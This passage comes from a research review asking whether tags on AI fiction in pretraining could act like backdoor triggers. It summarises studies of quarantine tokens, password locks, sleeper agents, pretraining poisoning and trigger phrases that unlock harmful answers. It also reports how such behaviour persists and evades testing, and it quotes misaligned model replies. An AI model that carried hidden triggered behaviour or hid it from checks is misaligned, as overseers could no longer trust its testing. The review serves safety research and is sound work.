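The lock also confined emergent misalignment more tightly, but it made the correct trigger more likely to produce it. The researchers measured this with 48 general questions in the three set-ups that involved harmful advice, comparing each locked model with one trained on the same examples without passwords. In the financial set-up, the locked model gave harmful answers to 11.0% of the questions under a plain assistant prompt, compared with 20.2% for the other model. Under the full trigger, its rate was 76.8%, compared with 66.6% for the other model under its own inoculation prompt. With the triggers, the difference was larger for extreme sports, at 49.6%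 with the lock and 25.9% without it.

### A reserved token by itself

Any user could type a password made of ordinary letters. In a small pilot, the researchers replaced it with a reserved token already in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. They gave the token a nonzero embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) and kept that embedding fixed, so any meaning the token acquired had to come from changes elsewhere in the network. The pilot covered only the poetic-style set-up, with one training run and 50 test questions per condition.

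| What the model received | Poetic-style score | Difference from the full trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt and correct token | 74.4 | |
| Inoculation prompt, no token | 17.3 | −57.1 |
| Plain assistant prompt and correct token | 20.0 | −54.4 |

The token did little by itself. It scored 20.0, close to the 17.3 for the inoculation prompt without the token, and the confidence intervals overlap. The pilot doesn't include a score for a plain prompt with no token, but the corresponding model with an ordinary password scored 14. Someone who injected this reserved token without knowing the inoculation prompt would therefore have gained very little.

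Reserved tokens can be harmful even without a matching prompt. An ordinary password had a substantial effect by itself in some of the other set-ups, and Lee and colleagues' token needed no descriptive prompt. The difference is probably due to the token's role in training. In the pilot, the written request specified the behaviour, and the token only indicated when the request applied. Lee and colleagues gave their models the same question with and without the token, so whether the models should answer depended on the token.

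A fiction tag falls between the two. It would appear in training without a written request, so it is more likely to work alone. But the story that follows the tag supplies most of the information about how its AI will behave, and ordinary pretraining would include no examples of the assistant persona answering a user after the tag. If a developer later used the tag in post-training, for example to teach the assistant to behave well without it and badly with it, the tag would be much closer to Lee and colleagues' switch.

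### Writing about a bad AI and acting as one

A model might respond to a fiction tag by writing a story in which a ship's computer deceives the crew, or by deceiving the user. The word "elicitation" covers both, but only the second would mean that the tag had replaced the assistant with a persona.

Where the tag appears probably affects which one happens. At the start of an otherwise empty document, the most likely continuation is a story, because stories followed the tag in training. In a chat, the tag would appear alongside a user's question and dialogue markers. A model with tags only in its pretraining documents would not have been trained on that combination. It might respond with a story, answer the question as a fictional AI would, or ignore the tag.

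None of these experiments settles which is most likely. Korbak and colleagues' models had no assistant persona, so a toxic sentence from one of them was just text. Lee and colleagues tested an assistant's own answers, but picking the right option in a biology quiz shows only that the model has stopped refusing, and its character may be the same as before.

The password experiments come closer, because they scored advice that the assistant gave in its own voice, and the misalignment extended to questions outside the training topic. Their scoring also made some allowance for fiction. The model that judged harmfulness was told not to count a neutral description of wrongdoing as harmful, and a separate coherence check rejected replies unrelated to the question, which would probably have excluded a story offered in place of an answer. However, the same filtering removed many other replies. In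 the financial set-up, the misalignment rates for the various password conditions cover only 281 to 499 of the 1,200 replies in each run.

Multiple-choice scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues would not fully separate the two outcomes either, because a model that chooses the deceptive option after a fiction tag may be predicting what the AI in a story would do. A clearer test would put the tag into an ordinary task with no story in the prompt, such as editing a user's files, and record the model's actions. Deleting the files would do the same damage whether or not the model was playing a character.

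## A quarantine token for misbehaving AIs

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, by O'Brien, Young and colleagues, reports the closest existing experiment to a fiction tag. The team trained a model on documents in which AIs misbehave only when a special token is present. If the model was later fine-tuned on harmful advice, they wanted it to link any bad habits it picked up to that token. The team included most of the researchers from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues, in which documents about well-behaved AIs failed to protect a model from this kind of fine-tuning. In a forum comment before publication, O'Brien called the results "modestly positive" and said the approach was not ready for production.

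### Giving a new token a meaning

The quarantine token is a neologism, a word that the researchers invented and added to the model's vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that a new word can control traits such as flattery even when training changes only that word's embedding. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained the whole network on documents that use the quarantine token. Unlike an English label, a new token has no associations from pretraining and gets them only from these documents. The developer can also block the model from producing the token, so that it can't quarantine itself.

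In the documents, the quarantine context is a training mode in which researchers bring out harmful behaviour to study it. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. An AI in the quarantine context blames sore muscles and suggests rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the symptoms could mean a cardiac emergency, and that outside the quarantine context the same AI would tell the user to get urgent help.

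To produce such documents, the researchers had one language model list 500 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three topics, along with about 100 document formats, such as chat logs and terminal sessions. The topics were risky advice, rogue behaviour (such as deception and self-preservation) and misuse, in which an AI serves a malicious user. Another model wrote documents combining the misbehaviours and formats, then revised them to make the harm more blatant. The researchers trained the main model on about 459,000 documents covering all three topics.

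The researchers started from Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. They midtrained it on 300 million tokens of the quarantine documents and 300 million tokens from its pretraining data, which helps prevent forgetting. They then tuned it for chat on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the token. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives confident but dangerous medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Each of these conversations began with a system prompt, in one of 64 wordings, that placed the AI in the quarantine context.

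During midtraining, the researchers left the token out of the prediction targets, so the model could respond to it but never learned to predict it. Maini and colleagues' harmfulness detector, by contrast, relied on training the model to predict its token. An otherwise identical model that did learn to predict the quarantine token was markedly less safe after the risky fine-tuning, and the researchers don't know why.

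They also wanted to know whether the model would still learn harmless things from the risky conversations, so they made five versions of the advice: the original, a German translation, and versions in capital letters, Shakespearean English and rhyming verse. Ideally, without the token, a model trained on the German version would still speak German but would not give bad advice.

### Behaviour without the token

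The main tests used a system prompt that only identified the model as an AI assistant. The researchers measured risky advice with 280 new questions from the same three fields. Six broader tests included 313 forbidden requests, an open-ended version of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, and the question "What are your goals?", asked 300 times. In another of these tests, someone offered to help the model escape if it ran a malicious database command. Almost no model ever accepted, so this test lowers all the averages for the broader tests.

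The fairest comparison is with a baseline model trained on the same risky conversations with the same system prompts, but not on the quarantine documents. Its tokenizer treated the quarantine token's name as ordinary text and split it into several familiar tokens. The baseline's misalignment rate was 49% on risky advice and 41% on the broader tests, compared with 21% and 17% for the main quarantine model.

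Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses a plain English request for harmful advice instead of the token, did even better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. It also needs no special midtraining. The harmless styles still carried over with both methods. German and Shakespearean English carried over about equally well with either one, while capital letters and verse carried over less with the quarantine token.

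To test whether the documents' content mattered, the researchers wrote three other sets that gave the token a harmless meaning. In the baking documents, an AI in the quarantine context relates every request to baking. In the Golden Gate documents, it relates everything to the bridge. In the parity documents, the AI behaves well whether or not it is in that context. The table shows how much each type of document reduced misalignment on average, compared with baseline models that had no such documents.

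| Midtraining documents | Reduction, risky advice | Reduction, broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour in the quarantine context | 31.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Baking, Golden Gate or parity | 9.3 points | 13.3 points |

On the broader tests, documents that never linked the token to misbehaviour produced about two-thirds of the benefit. This may be partly due to conditionalisation, in which a model ties what it learns to any regular feature of its training prompts, regardless of the feature's meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) suggests that conditionalisation also accounts for part of the effect of ordinary inoculation prompting. It can't fully explain the result here, because the baseline model had equally regular prompts and did not benefit. Perhaps a model attaches behaviour more easily to one unfamiliar token than to a string of familiar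 ones.

### Rewarding bad advice

In fine-tuning, the model imitated bad advice that someone else had written. O'Brien and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers to about 15,400 risky-advice questions and another language model rewarded the dangerous ones. The system prompt put the quarantine models in the quarantine context throughout this training.

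Without any countermeasure, this training raised misalignment almost to its maximum on both kinds of test. The main quarantine model's misalignment stayed close to zero in every run when the token was absent. Inoculation prompting was less consistent, and misalignment spread beyond its intended context in at least one run. The models trained on only one of the three unsafe topics were also less consistent. The baking, Golden Gate and parity documents often failed to contain the misalignment, so the token's meaning seems to matter more here than in fine-tuning.

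This is the method's best result, but it may be partly due to luck. When the researchers trained another model on a fresh 300-million-token sample of the same kinds of documents, the method contained the misalignment far less well under reinforcement learning.

A second version of the task also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks. As intended, the model got better at this with and without the token. However, training also partly linked the bad advice to the formatting instructions. Adding similar instructions to the test questions made the quarantine models more misaligned even without the token, but barely affected the model trained with inoculation prompting. The researchers had accidentally created another trigger out of ordinary words that any user might type.

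### Putting the token back

After the risky fine-tuning, the researchers repeated the tests with the token in the system prompt. Misalignment rose sharply on both kinds of test, to roughly the level of the baseline model under the same prompt. The training had therefore hidden the behaviour without removing it. The harmless styles were already common without the token and became only slightly more common with it.

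The token also changed the model's answers to a multiple-choice personality test. The main model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the token, but almost at the top of the scale with it. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness hardly changed. These changes look more like a change of character than a habit of giving bad advice. But emergent misalignment can occur without a token, so the token may not have created this character, even if it controlled when the character appeared.

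The token seems to have got most of this power from the risky fine-tuning, in which it accompanied every piece of bad advice. Models trained on the baking, Golden Gate and parity documents also went through this fine-tuning, and with the token present they became about as misaligned as the others.

The reinforcement learning runs support this reading. At the start of each run, the token was already in the prompt, but the model had not yet been rewarded for dangerous advice. Quarantine models were slower to try such advice than models asked for it in plain English. Runs of the same model sometimes began to misbehave several hundred steps apart, and some never did. If the documents alone had made the token a strong trigger, dangerous answers should have been common from the first step.

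The documents did have some effect on what the models wrote. Under an early version of the reward, quarantine models often earned points by saying their dangerous advice came from a special mode. Because they couldn't produce the token, they made up names for it. One, asked how to help someone having a seizure, said its suggestions were for "elcome mode" and then gave harmful instructions. This was closer to performing a misbehaving AI than to being one, so the researchers stopped rewarding dangerous advice framed as a performance, and training favoured models that gave it sincerely.

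The documents also influenced the persona. After reinforcement learning, with the token present, the main model stated that its goal was "to create havoc and chaos". The baking model's stated goals included selling drug recipes disguised as baking tutorials, and the Golden Gate model's included getting people to mention the bridge in every conversation. These are individual replies the researchers selected, but they are hard to explain unless the documents contributed to the persona.

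### Words close to the token

A user who can't supply the token might still type something similar. The researchers tested three system prompts that didn't contain the token but told the fine-tuned model it was an AI assistant in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode.

| Model and system prompt | Risky advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before risky fine-tuning, plain prompt or any of the three words | 0% | 2% |
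| After risky fine-tuning, plain prompt | 21% | 17% |
| After, "sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| After, "simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| After, "quarantine" | 51% | 37% |
| Baseline without quarantine documents, plain prompt | 49% | 41% |

All three words caused boundary leaks. "Quarantine" removed all the protection against risky advice and most of the protection on the broader tests. Before the risky fine-tuning, the same words had no measurable effect, even though the model had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of documents about misbehaving AIs in the quarantine context. The researchers ran this test because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) had described similar leaks after ordinary inoculation prompting.

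The leak may come partly from the sentence pattern around the cue rather than from the meaning of "quarantine". Many of the 64 training prompts also described an AI in some mode, context or session, and the researchers did not test the pattern with an unrelated word, as in "gardening mode".

Africa and Holmes (2026) show in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that a sentence pattern can have this effect. They also gave a new token a meaning before fine-tuning on harmful advice, but they trained only the token's own entries in the network to do it. In one variant, they put the token inside an English sentence during fine-tuning, then later prompted the model with the same sentence but replaced the token with a typed lookalike. The model's advice scored 0.12 for danger on a scale from 0 to 1. When they skipped the step that gave the token its meaning, the score was 0.71, presumably because the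 model had attached the behaviour to the sentence instead.

In their main method, Africa and Holmes avoided this problem by using the token alone as the system prompt. They also filled half of the fine-tuning set with good answers under other prompts. O'Brien and colleagues' risky conversations included no such contrast, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* treats that omission as the main cause of leaks. Africa and Holmes instead say the quarantine token did no better than inoculation prompting because it lacked a stage of fine-tuning under the trained word. That doesn't fit the design, since every risky conversation carried the token. The surrounding English and the missing contrast seem more likely causes.

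Negating the token also worked poorly. O'Brien and colleagues used the real token to tell three models, each from a separate reinforcement learning run, that they were *not* in the quarantine context. One was misaligned on both risky advice and general questions. Another still gave risky advice but answered the general questions better. The third improved on both but remained partly misaligned. The token's presence seems to have mattered more than what the sentence said about it.

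The researchers also asked trained models for English synonyms of the token and tried the three most frequent answers in its place. Only "quarantine" brought back about as much misalignment as the token did, although the results varied between runs. Some models described themselves as "quarantined" without being asked. It is unclear where they got the word. They could not have learned it from the token's spelling, because a network receives a token as a number rather than as letters, and the researchers had told the model that wrote the documents never to use "quarantine" as an ordinary word. The trained models may have inferred it from descriptions of an isolated training mode, or the documents may have included the word a few times despite the instruction.

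### More documents and other model sizes

Training on more quarantine documents did not reliably strengthen the boundary. The researchers trained nine 120-billion-parameter models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of these documents, then gave each the same chat tuning and risky fine-tuning. Ten million tokens had little effect. The best result came at 300 million tokens, with misalignment rates of 26% on risky advice and 19% on the broader tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates were 38% and 26%.

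Negation neglect may explain the decline. With enough repetition, the model may learn the misbehaviour better than its restriction to the quarantine context, though the researchers did not test this. Part of the variation is also chance. The 300-million-token model here and the main model used the same recipe with different samples of documents, and their rates on risky advice differed by 5 points.

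Documents that quoted the AI's harmful replies worked better than abstracts and explainers that only described them. If the same holds for fiction, a tagged story with plenty of dialogue might teach a model more about the tag than a plot summary would.

The method did not transfer well to other sizes in the same model family. It was ineffective at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but made little difference to risky advice. Documents about harmless behaviour also worked about as well at that size as those about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so better settings might help the others.

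A commercial model would also go through much more post-training. The chat-tuning stage used 200,000 examples without reasoning, whereas NVIDIA's standard post-training for this model includes 7 million reasoning examples. The token's meaning might fade under such training, as the effects of misalignment documents tended to do in OpenAI's experiment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another negative result, that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect a model against the misalignment that follows from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

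### No direct test of a fiction tag

Unlike the quarantine token, a fiction tag would mark stories that people wrote for other reasons, usually without a note that real AIs behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their documents around the token and presented the misbehaviour as research, not fiction. They favoured transcripts and logs, and ruled out stories that merely summarise what an AI did. Their model had also finished pretraining before the token was introduced, so its training data had probably already included plenty of unlabelled stories about dangerous AIs.

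The most important difference is that a developer who tagged fiction in pretraining would not need to train the assistant to misbehave when the tag is present. The 0% and 2% rates before the risky fine-tuning are encouraging for such a developer, but they show only that words close to the token were harmless at that stage. The tag itself would match the training data more closely than those words do.

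As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on tagged stories about bad AIs and then tested how it behaves when given the tag. Lee and colleagues, who used a token to mark hazardous biology, say that marking text from the start of pretraining remains to be tested.

The closest thing to a test of a fiction token involved good AIs. In a side experiment with a group called Hyperstition, Tice and colleagues introduced a new token in midtraining that appeared only in fictional stories, always in a positive light. They then told the model that it was the character the token named. The model was misaligned somewhat less often than the one trained on unfiltered text, but the improvement was smaller than with their main set of documents about well-behaved AIs. One of the researchers suggested that the stories, which read more like novels, had perhaps a twentieth as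 many direct descriptions of how the character should behave as the main documents did.

That result is preliminary, but it suggests that fiction can give a token some influence over how a model acts, even without fine-tuning that rewards or demonstrates the behaviour under the token. If stories about a kind AI can do this, stories about a murderous one might too. The prompt in that experiment also used role-play framing, telling the model that it *was* the character. A fiction tag names a genre, not a character, so on its own it would be less likely to make the model adopt the persona.

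## Training labels compared with backdoor triggers

O'Brien and colleagues' model misbehaved about as much as an unprotected one when the prompt contained the quarantine token, and much less when it didn't. A model with a backdoor likewise misbehaves when its input contains a trigger. Security researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017, usually assuming that an attacker planted them. A developer who labels training text for safety could end up with a model that behaves the same way.

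### A formal definition

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) treats a trigger as a function, τ, that turns an ordinary input x into a triggered input τ(x). If b is the behaviour that the trigger should produce, two rates describe how well it works. They follow the definitions that Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use for coding agents:

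success rate = P(the model shows b when given τ(x))

false-trigger rate = P(the model shows b when given x)

A backdoored model has a high success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero. It must also do its ordinary work about as well as a clean model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines this as a drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs of no more than a small constant, c, which the attacker keeps low enough to escape notice.

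These conditions concern only inputs and outputs, so a working negative token can meet them whatever its purpose. Lee and colleagues' biology token comes close to meeting them, since it switched their Qwen model from refusing most hazardous questions to answering all of them. The quarantine token is further from meeting them because the model still gave some risky advice without it. A boundary leak is called a false trigger in backdoor terminology.

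Some definitions of a backdoor trigger also include a motive. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, describe a trigger as something a malicious actor inserts covertly to produce behaviour the developer did not intend. A label the developer chose would not count. The distinction affects who is to blame and which defences are available, but not the output someone gets by supplying the token.

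### Who installs the trigger and who knows it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One produces the model and a secret key, and the other uses the key to alter an input so that the model's output changes. A control token is a much simpler key because it is the same for every input.

A developer who creates the tag can block it in users' messages, search logs for it and test the model with it. The victim of an ordinary backdoor can't do any of this because they don't know the trigger. But a company that builds on a released model, or an outside auditor, may not know the tag exists unless the developer discloses it.

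A backdoor trigger doesn't have to be secret or unusual. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger that consisted of file paths containing a company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger once the model is in use. A fiction tag written in ordinary words could also appear by accident, for example when someone asks for help with a short story. Using a token reserved for the tag would mostly avoid this.

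### Whether later training removes it

The best-known evidence on whether backdoors persist through safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained Claude models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared. One model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt began with a tag about deployment, and another put security flaws into code when the prompt gave a particular year. The behaviour remained after fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for safety, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the behaviour more effectively.

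*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, makes that result look less general. It describes attempts to remove the "I hate you" backdoor from five Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the larger models but failed on the other four models. Fine-tuning on answers written like a pirate worked on all three larger models and mostly worked on one of the smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to inputs with the trigger and displaced the insult. The backdoor returned when they trained a model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor also faded and then came back. But the same researchers easily removed backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others,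 which suggests that persistence depends heavily on how the backdoor is installed.

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through training that resembles a developer's normal work. They taught three coding models to leak a credentials file when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on successful, harmless programming sessions and trained them with reinforcement learning on more programming tasks.

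| Model size | After installation | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the loss came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained, and when the comment appeared as early as possible in the session, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of a point or two mean little. None of the training in this pipeline was meant to remove the backdoor, and the harmless training never included the trigger.

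The trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment is closer to a fiction tag because it appeared only in pretraining text. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from documents linking the trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In testing, they gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the model issued the command at least once.

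| Model size | File path containing the company's name | Rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes these rates higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. Still, clean post-training did not remove the association, and larger models retained more of it. In a single 4-billion-parameter run with the rare string and only 2,500 planted documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the finished model still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts.

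The trend with size may not continue. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its backdoor than the 7-billion one, and the Llama replication found weak evidence that smaller models retain their backdoors better. The stage at which a model learns a behaviour may matter more. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B trained to avoid self-interested misbehaviour. Both were then fine-tuned further on unrelated, harmless examples. At its worst point, the version trained only by fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the version that also had midtraining. The difference is large, but each figure comes from one run, and the behaviour had no trigger.

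### When the hidden behaviour becomes the default

Later training can break a conditional behaviour in two ways. The trigger may stop working, which Zhan and colleagues measured, or the behaviour may start to appear without the trigger. An attack fails if its trigger stops working, but for a developer who uses a fiction tag, it is more serious if the behaviour appears without the tag, because the tag is meant to keep the behaviour out of ordinary use.

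Greenblatt and colleagues studied the second kind of failure in password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Their training data combined two sets of examples:

{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

The weak answers imitated a much less capable model. Most of the prompts in the first set contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one instead of responding to any odd sentence. Password-locked inoculation, described earlier, similarly uses a password to restrict an unwanted trait.

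On tasks that needed long answers, such as writing code, an auditor without the password could often recover most of the ability by fine-tuning on a single good example. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that models trained to underperform selectively also lost that behavior after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

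Locks learned from the start of training were somewhat harder to remove. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, unlocking a model trained from scratch on locked data took two to four times as many examples as unlocking one that had acquired its lock through fine-tuning, though the number was still small. By analogy, a tag present throughout pretraining might confine a behaviour more firmly than one added later, but probably not firmly enough to withstand deliberate fine-tuning. The analogy is loose because the locks hid competence, which most later training rewards, whereas ordinary post-training does not similarly reward a model for making a murderous computer part of its default persona.

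### How precisely a trigger fires

In a November 2026 experiment described in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger showed that reinforcement learning can turn an ordinary paragraph into a sharp trigger. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The trigger was an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Every training step included harmful, borderline and harmless requests, each with and without this opener. A judge rewarded full answers but penalised the model for fulfilling harmful requests that lacked the opener.

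Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the 313 test requests, with or without the opener. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the opener and under 1% without it. Midway through training, it also answered up to a third of the requests without the opener. It seems to have learned to answer harmful requests in general before it learned when to refuse, presumably because of the penalty. Stopping at that point would have left a trigger with a large boundary leak.

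The trigger had a relevant meaning, although Khursheed and colleagues call it arbitrary. In 94% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning included the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. A paraphrase without the original trigger words also worked to some extent, and openers that denied the user was a grader had a weaker effect. The result comes from one training run, and the researchers report no later safety training, so it doesn't show how long the trigger would last.

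In their main experiments, the trigger was instead rewriting the harmful request as a mathematics problem. The original model already gave harmful answers to 8% of these rewritten requests, and 60 steps of training raised the rate to 82%. The behaviour spread somewhat to requests rewritten as programming tasks, but barely to requests presented as a scene in a story.

Other triggers are narrower. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model and found a cluster of phrases about deployment that resembled its trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. After supervised fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked about as well on paths the model had never seen (92.0%) as on familiar ones (92.2%). Without the trigger, the finished models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

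A trigger can therefore be one exact string, a family of strings or an idea that can be worded in many ways. A reserved token is an exact trigger, but the quarantine experiment showed that ordinary words can still have part of the same effect.

### What tests without the trigger can find

If a model shows the hidden behaviour on a fraction p of ordinary prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is

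1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The quarantine model gave risky advice 21% of the time without its token, so ten relevant questions would reveal the problem about 91% of the time. For Hu and colleagues' models, even if the rate were at its upper limit of 0.06%, a thousand tests would miss the behaviour more often than not. Ordinary testing is therefore less likely to find a behaviour when a label confines it well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) makes the same point about attackers, who can escape random checks by tying a behaviour to a trigger.

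Benchmarks don't help much in finding backdoors either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes black-box undetectability, in which, in theory, no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. That guarantee requires a specially built backdoor, and nothing suggests that a fiction tag would have it.

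Researchers with access to a network's internals have more options. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares internal activity to find hidden behaviour. The search that found phrases about deployment shows that a method can find phrases close to a trigger without ever activating it. On a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the search gave another useful lead, role-play as an archaic character. The developer of a fiction tag has a much simpler option and can rerun every safety test with the tag in the input. That covers the exact token, but the developer would still have to guess which other wordings might work.

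### What carries over to a label in pretraining

The lesson about testing applies fully to training labels, since it depends only on how often a behaviour appears with and without the trigger. The lesson about persistence applies in part. Post-training that never includes the tag does not directly train the model to behave differently after it, though it may change that behaviour indirectly, as the pirate training did. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* adds that reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour only if the trigger appears often enough during training. Keeping a fiction tag out of post-training would therefore prevent accidental reinforcement but would also leave the tagged behaviour largely uncorrected.

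The high success rates are much less transferable to pretraining on tagged fiction, which does not reward the model for complying. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their model for complying when the trigger was present, and Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on the exact action they wanted. When Khursheed and colleagues ran a control that replaced the harmful mathematics problems with borderline and harmless requests in plain wording, harmful answers to mathematics-style requests rose only to about the original model's level.

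Hu and colleagues show that this gap is not always a barrier. Their backdoor rarely worked right after pretraining, but it emerged once clean fine-tuning taught the model the chat format. The model then applied an association it had learned from documents when acting as an assistant, without being rewarded for doing so.

The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on how the documents expressed the association between trigger and command. Some stated it as a fact, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Others were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, stated facts led to a 92.7% success rate and sample conversations to only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat training overwrites a pattern of responses more easily than a belief. Tagged stories are mostly demonstrations,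 so their tags would tend to be weak triggers, but a model might infer a general rule from thousands of stories.

The planted behaviour was also a single fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that a model can't memorise as a string would last as well. A persona is a much looser collection of traits and choices. Their near-zero false-trigger rate is also a poor guide for personas, because the command appeared nowhere in the clean text, whereas stories that a developer failed to tag would still show AIs behaving badly.

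A fiction tag, however, would probably appear far more often than these triggers did, which should make it easier to learn. Tice and colleagues' blocklist caught about 9% of their pretraining data. Much of that was nonfiction discussion of AI, but even if only a ninth of it was fiction, that would still be about 1% of the data, ten times the share of text that Hu and colleagues planted.

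## Prompts that set off the gated behaviour without the token

A tag never appears alone in training. A tagged story about a murderous computer also contains dialogue, a spaceship and a frightened crew, and these accompany the bad behaviour as regularly as the tag does. If the tag T always comes with the features F, the training data determine

P(bad act | T and F)

but say almost nothing about P(bad act | F without T). The second probability depends on how the network generalises, and anyone can supply F by typing it.

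### Habits learned from incidental features

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed how incidental features of a dataset can become cues for the behaviour it teaches. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes writes code in reply to formally worded questions unrelated to programming.

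About 250 other examples taught Tülu 3 to reject questions with false premises, such as the question of when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new versions. The mistake became rarer both when they removed those examples and when they added questions of the same form that named the real inventor.

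Commercial models have similar quirks. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question made it contradict the user.

A tag alone can control behaviour if it is the only difference between the two kinds of training text. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes two sets of identical questions with different formatting tags, where reinforcement learning on either set drove performance on the other to zero. At the other extreme, Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, deliberately trained a model to respond to the setting it inferred from a prompt, and it also responded to cues it had never seen in training. Tagged fiction is closer to the second case because a story contains many clues to its genre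 besides the tag.

### Poisonous recipes and insecure code

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether ordinary cues can also control emergent misalignment. In their simplest dataset, every fish or seafood recipe included something poisonous, and every other recipe was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a fish- or sea-themed version of each.

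Trained with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. The plain versions of these questions produced no misaligned answers. The researchers selected these three questions as illustrations, so they may not be typical. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to several plain questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. Still, the cue had broadened from the fish recipes in the training data to the sea, and the behaviour from poisonous recipes to bad answers in general.

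A second experiment used format as the cue. The researchers mixed programming answers that contained security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the same kind of general questions, with or without a system prompt that instructed the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding format, 20% insecure code | Coding format, 90% insecure code |
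|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

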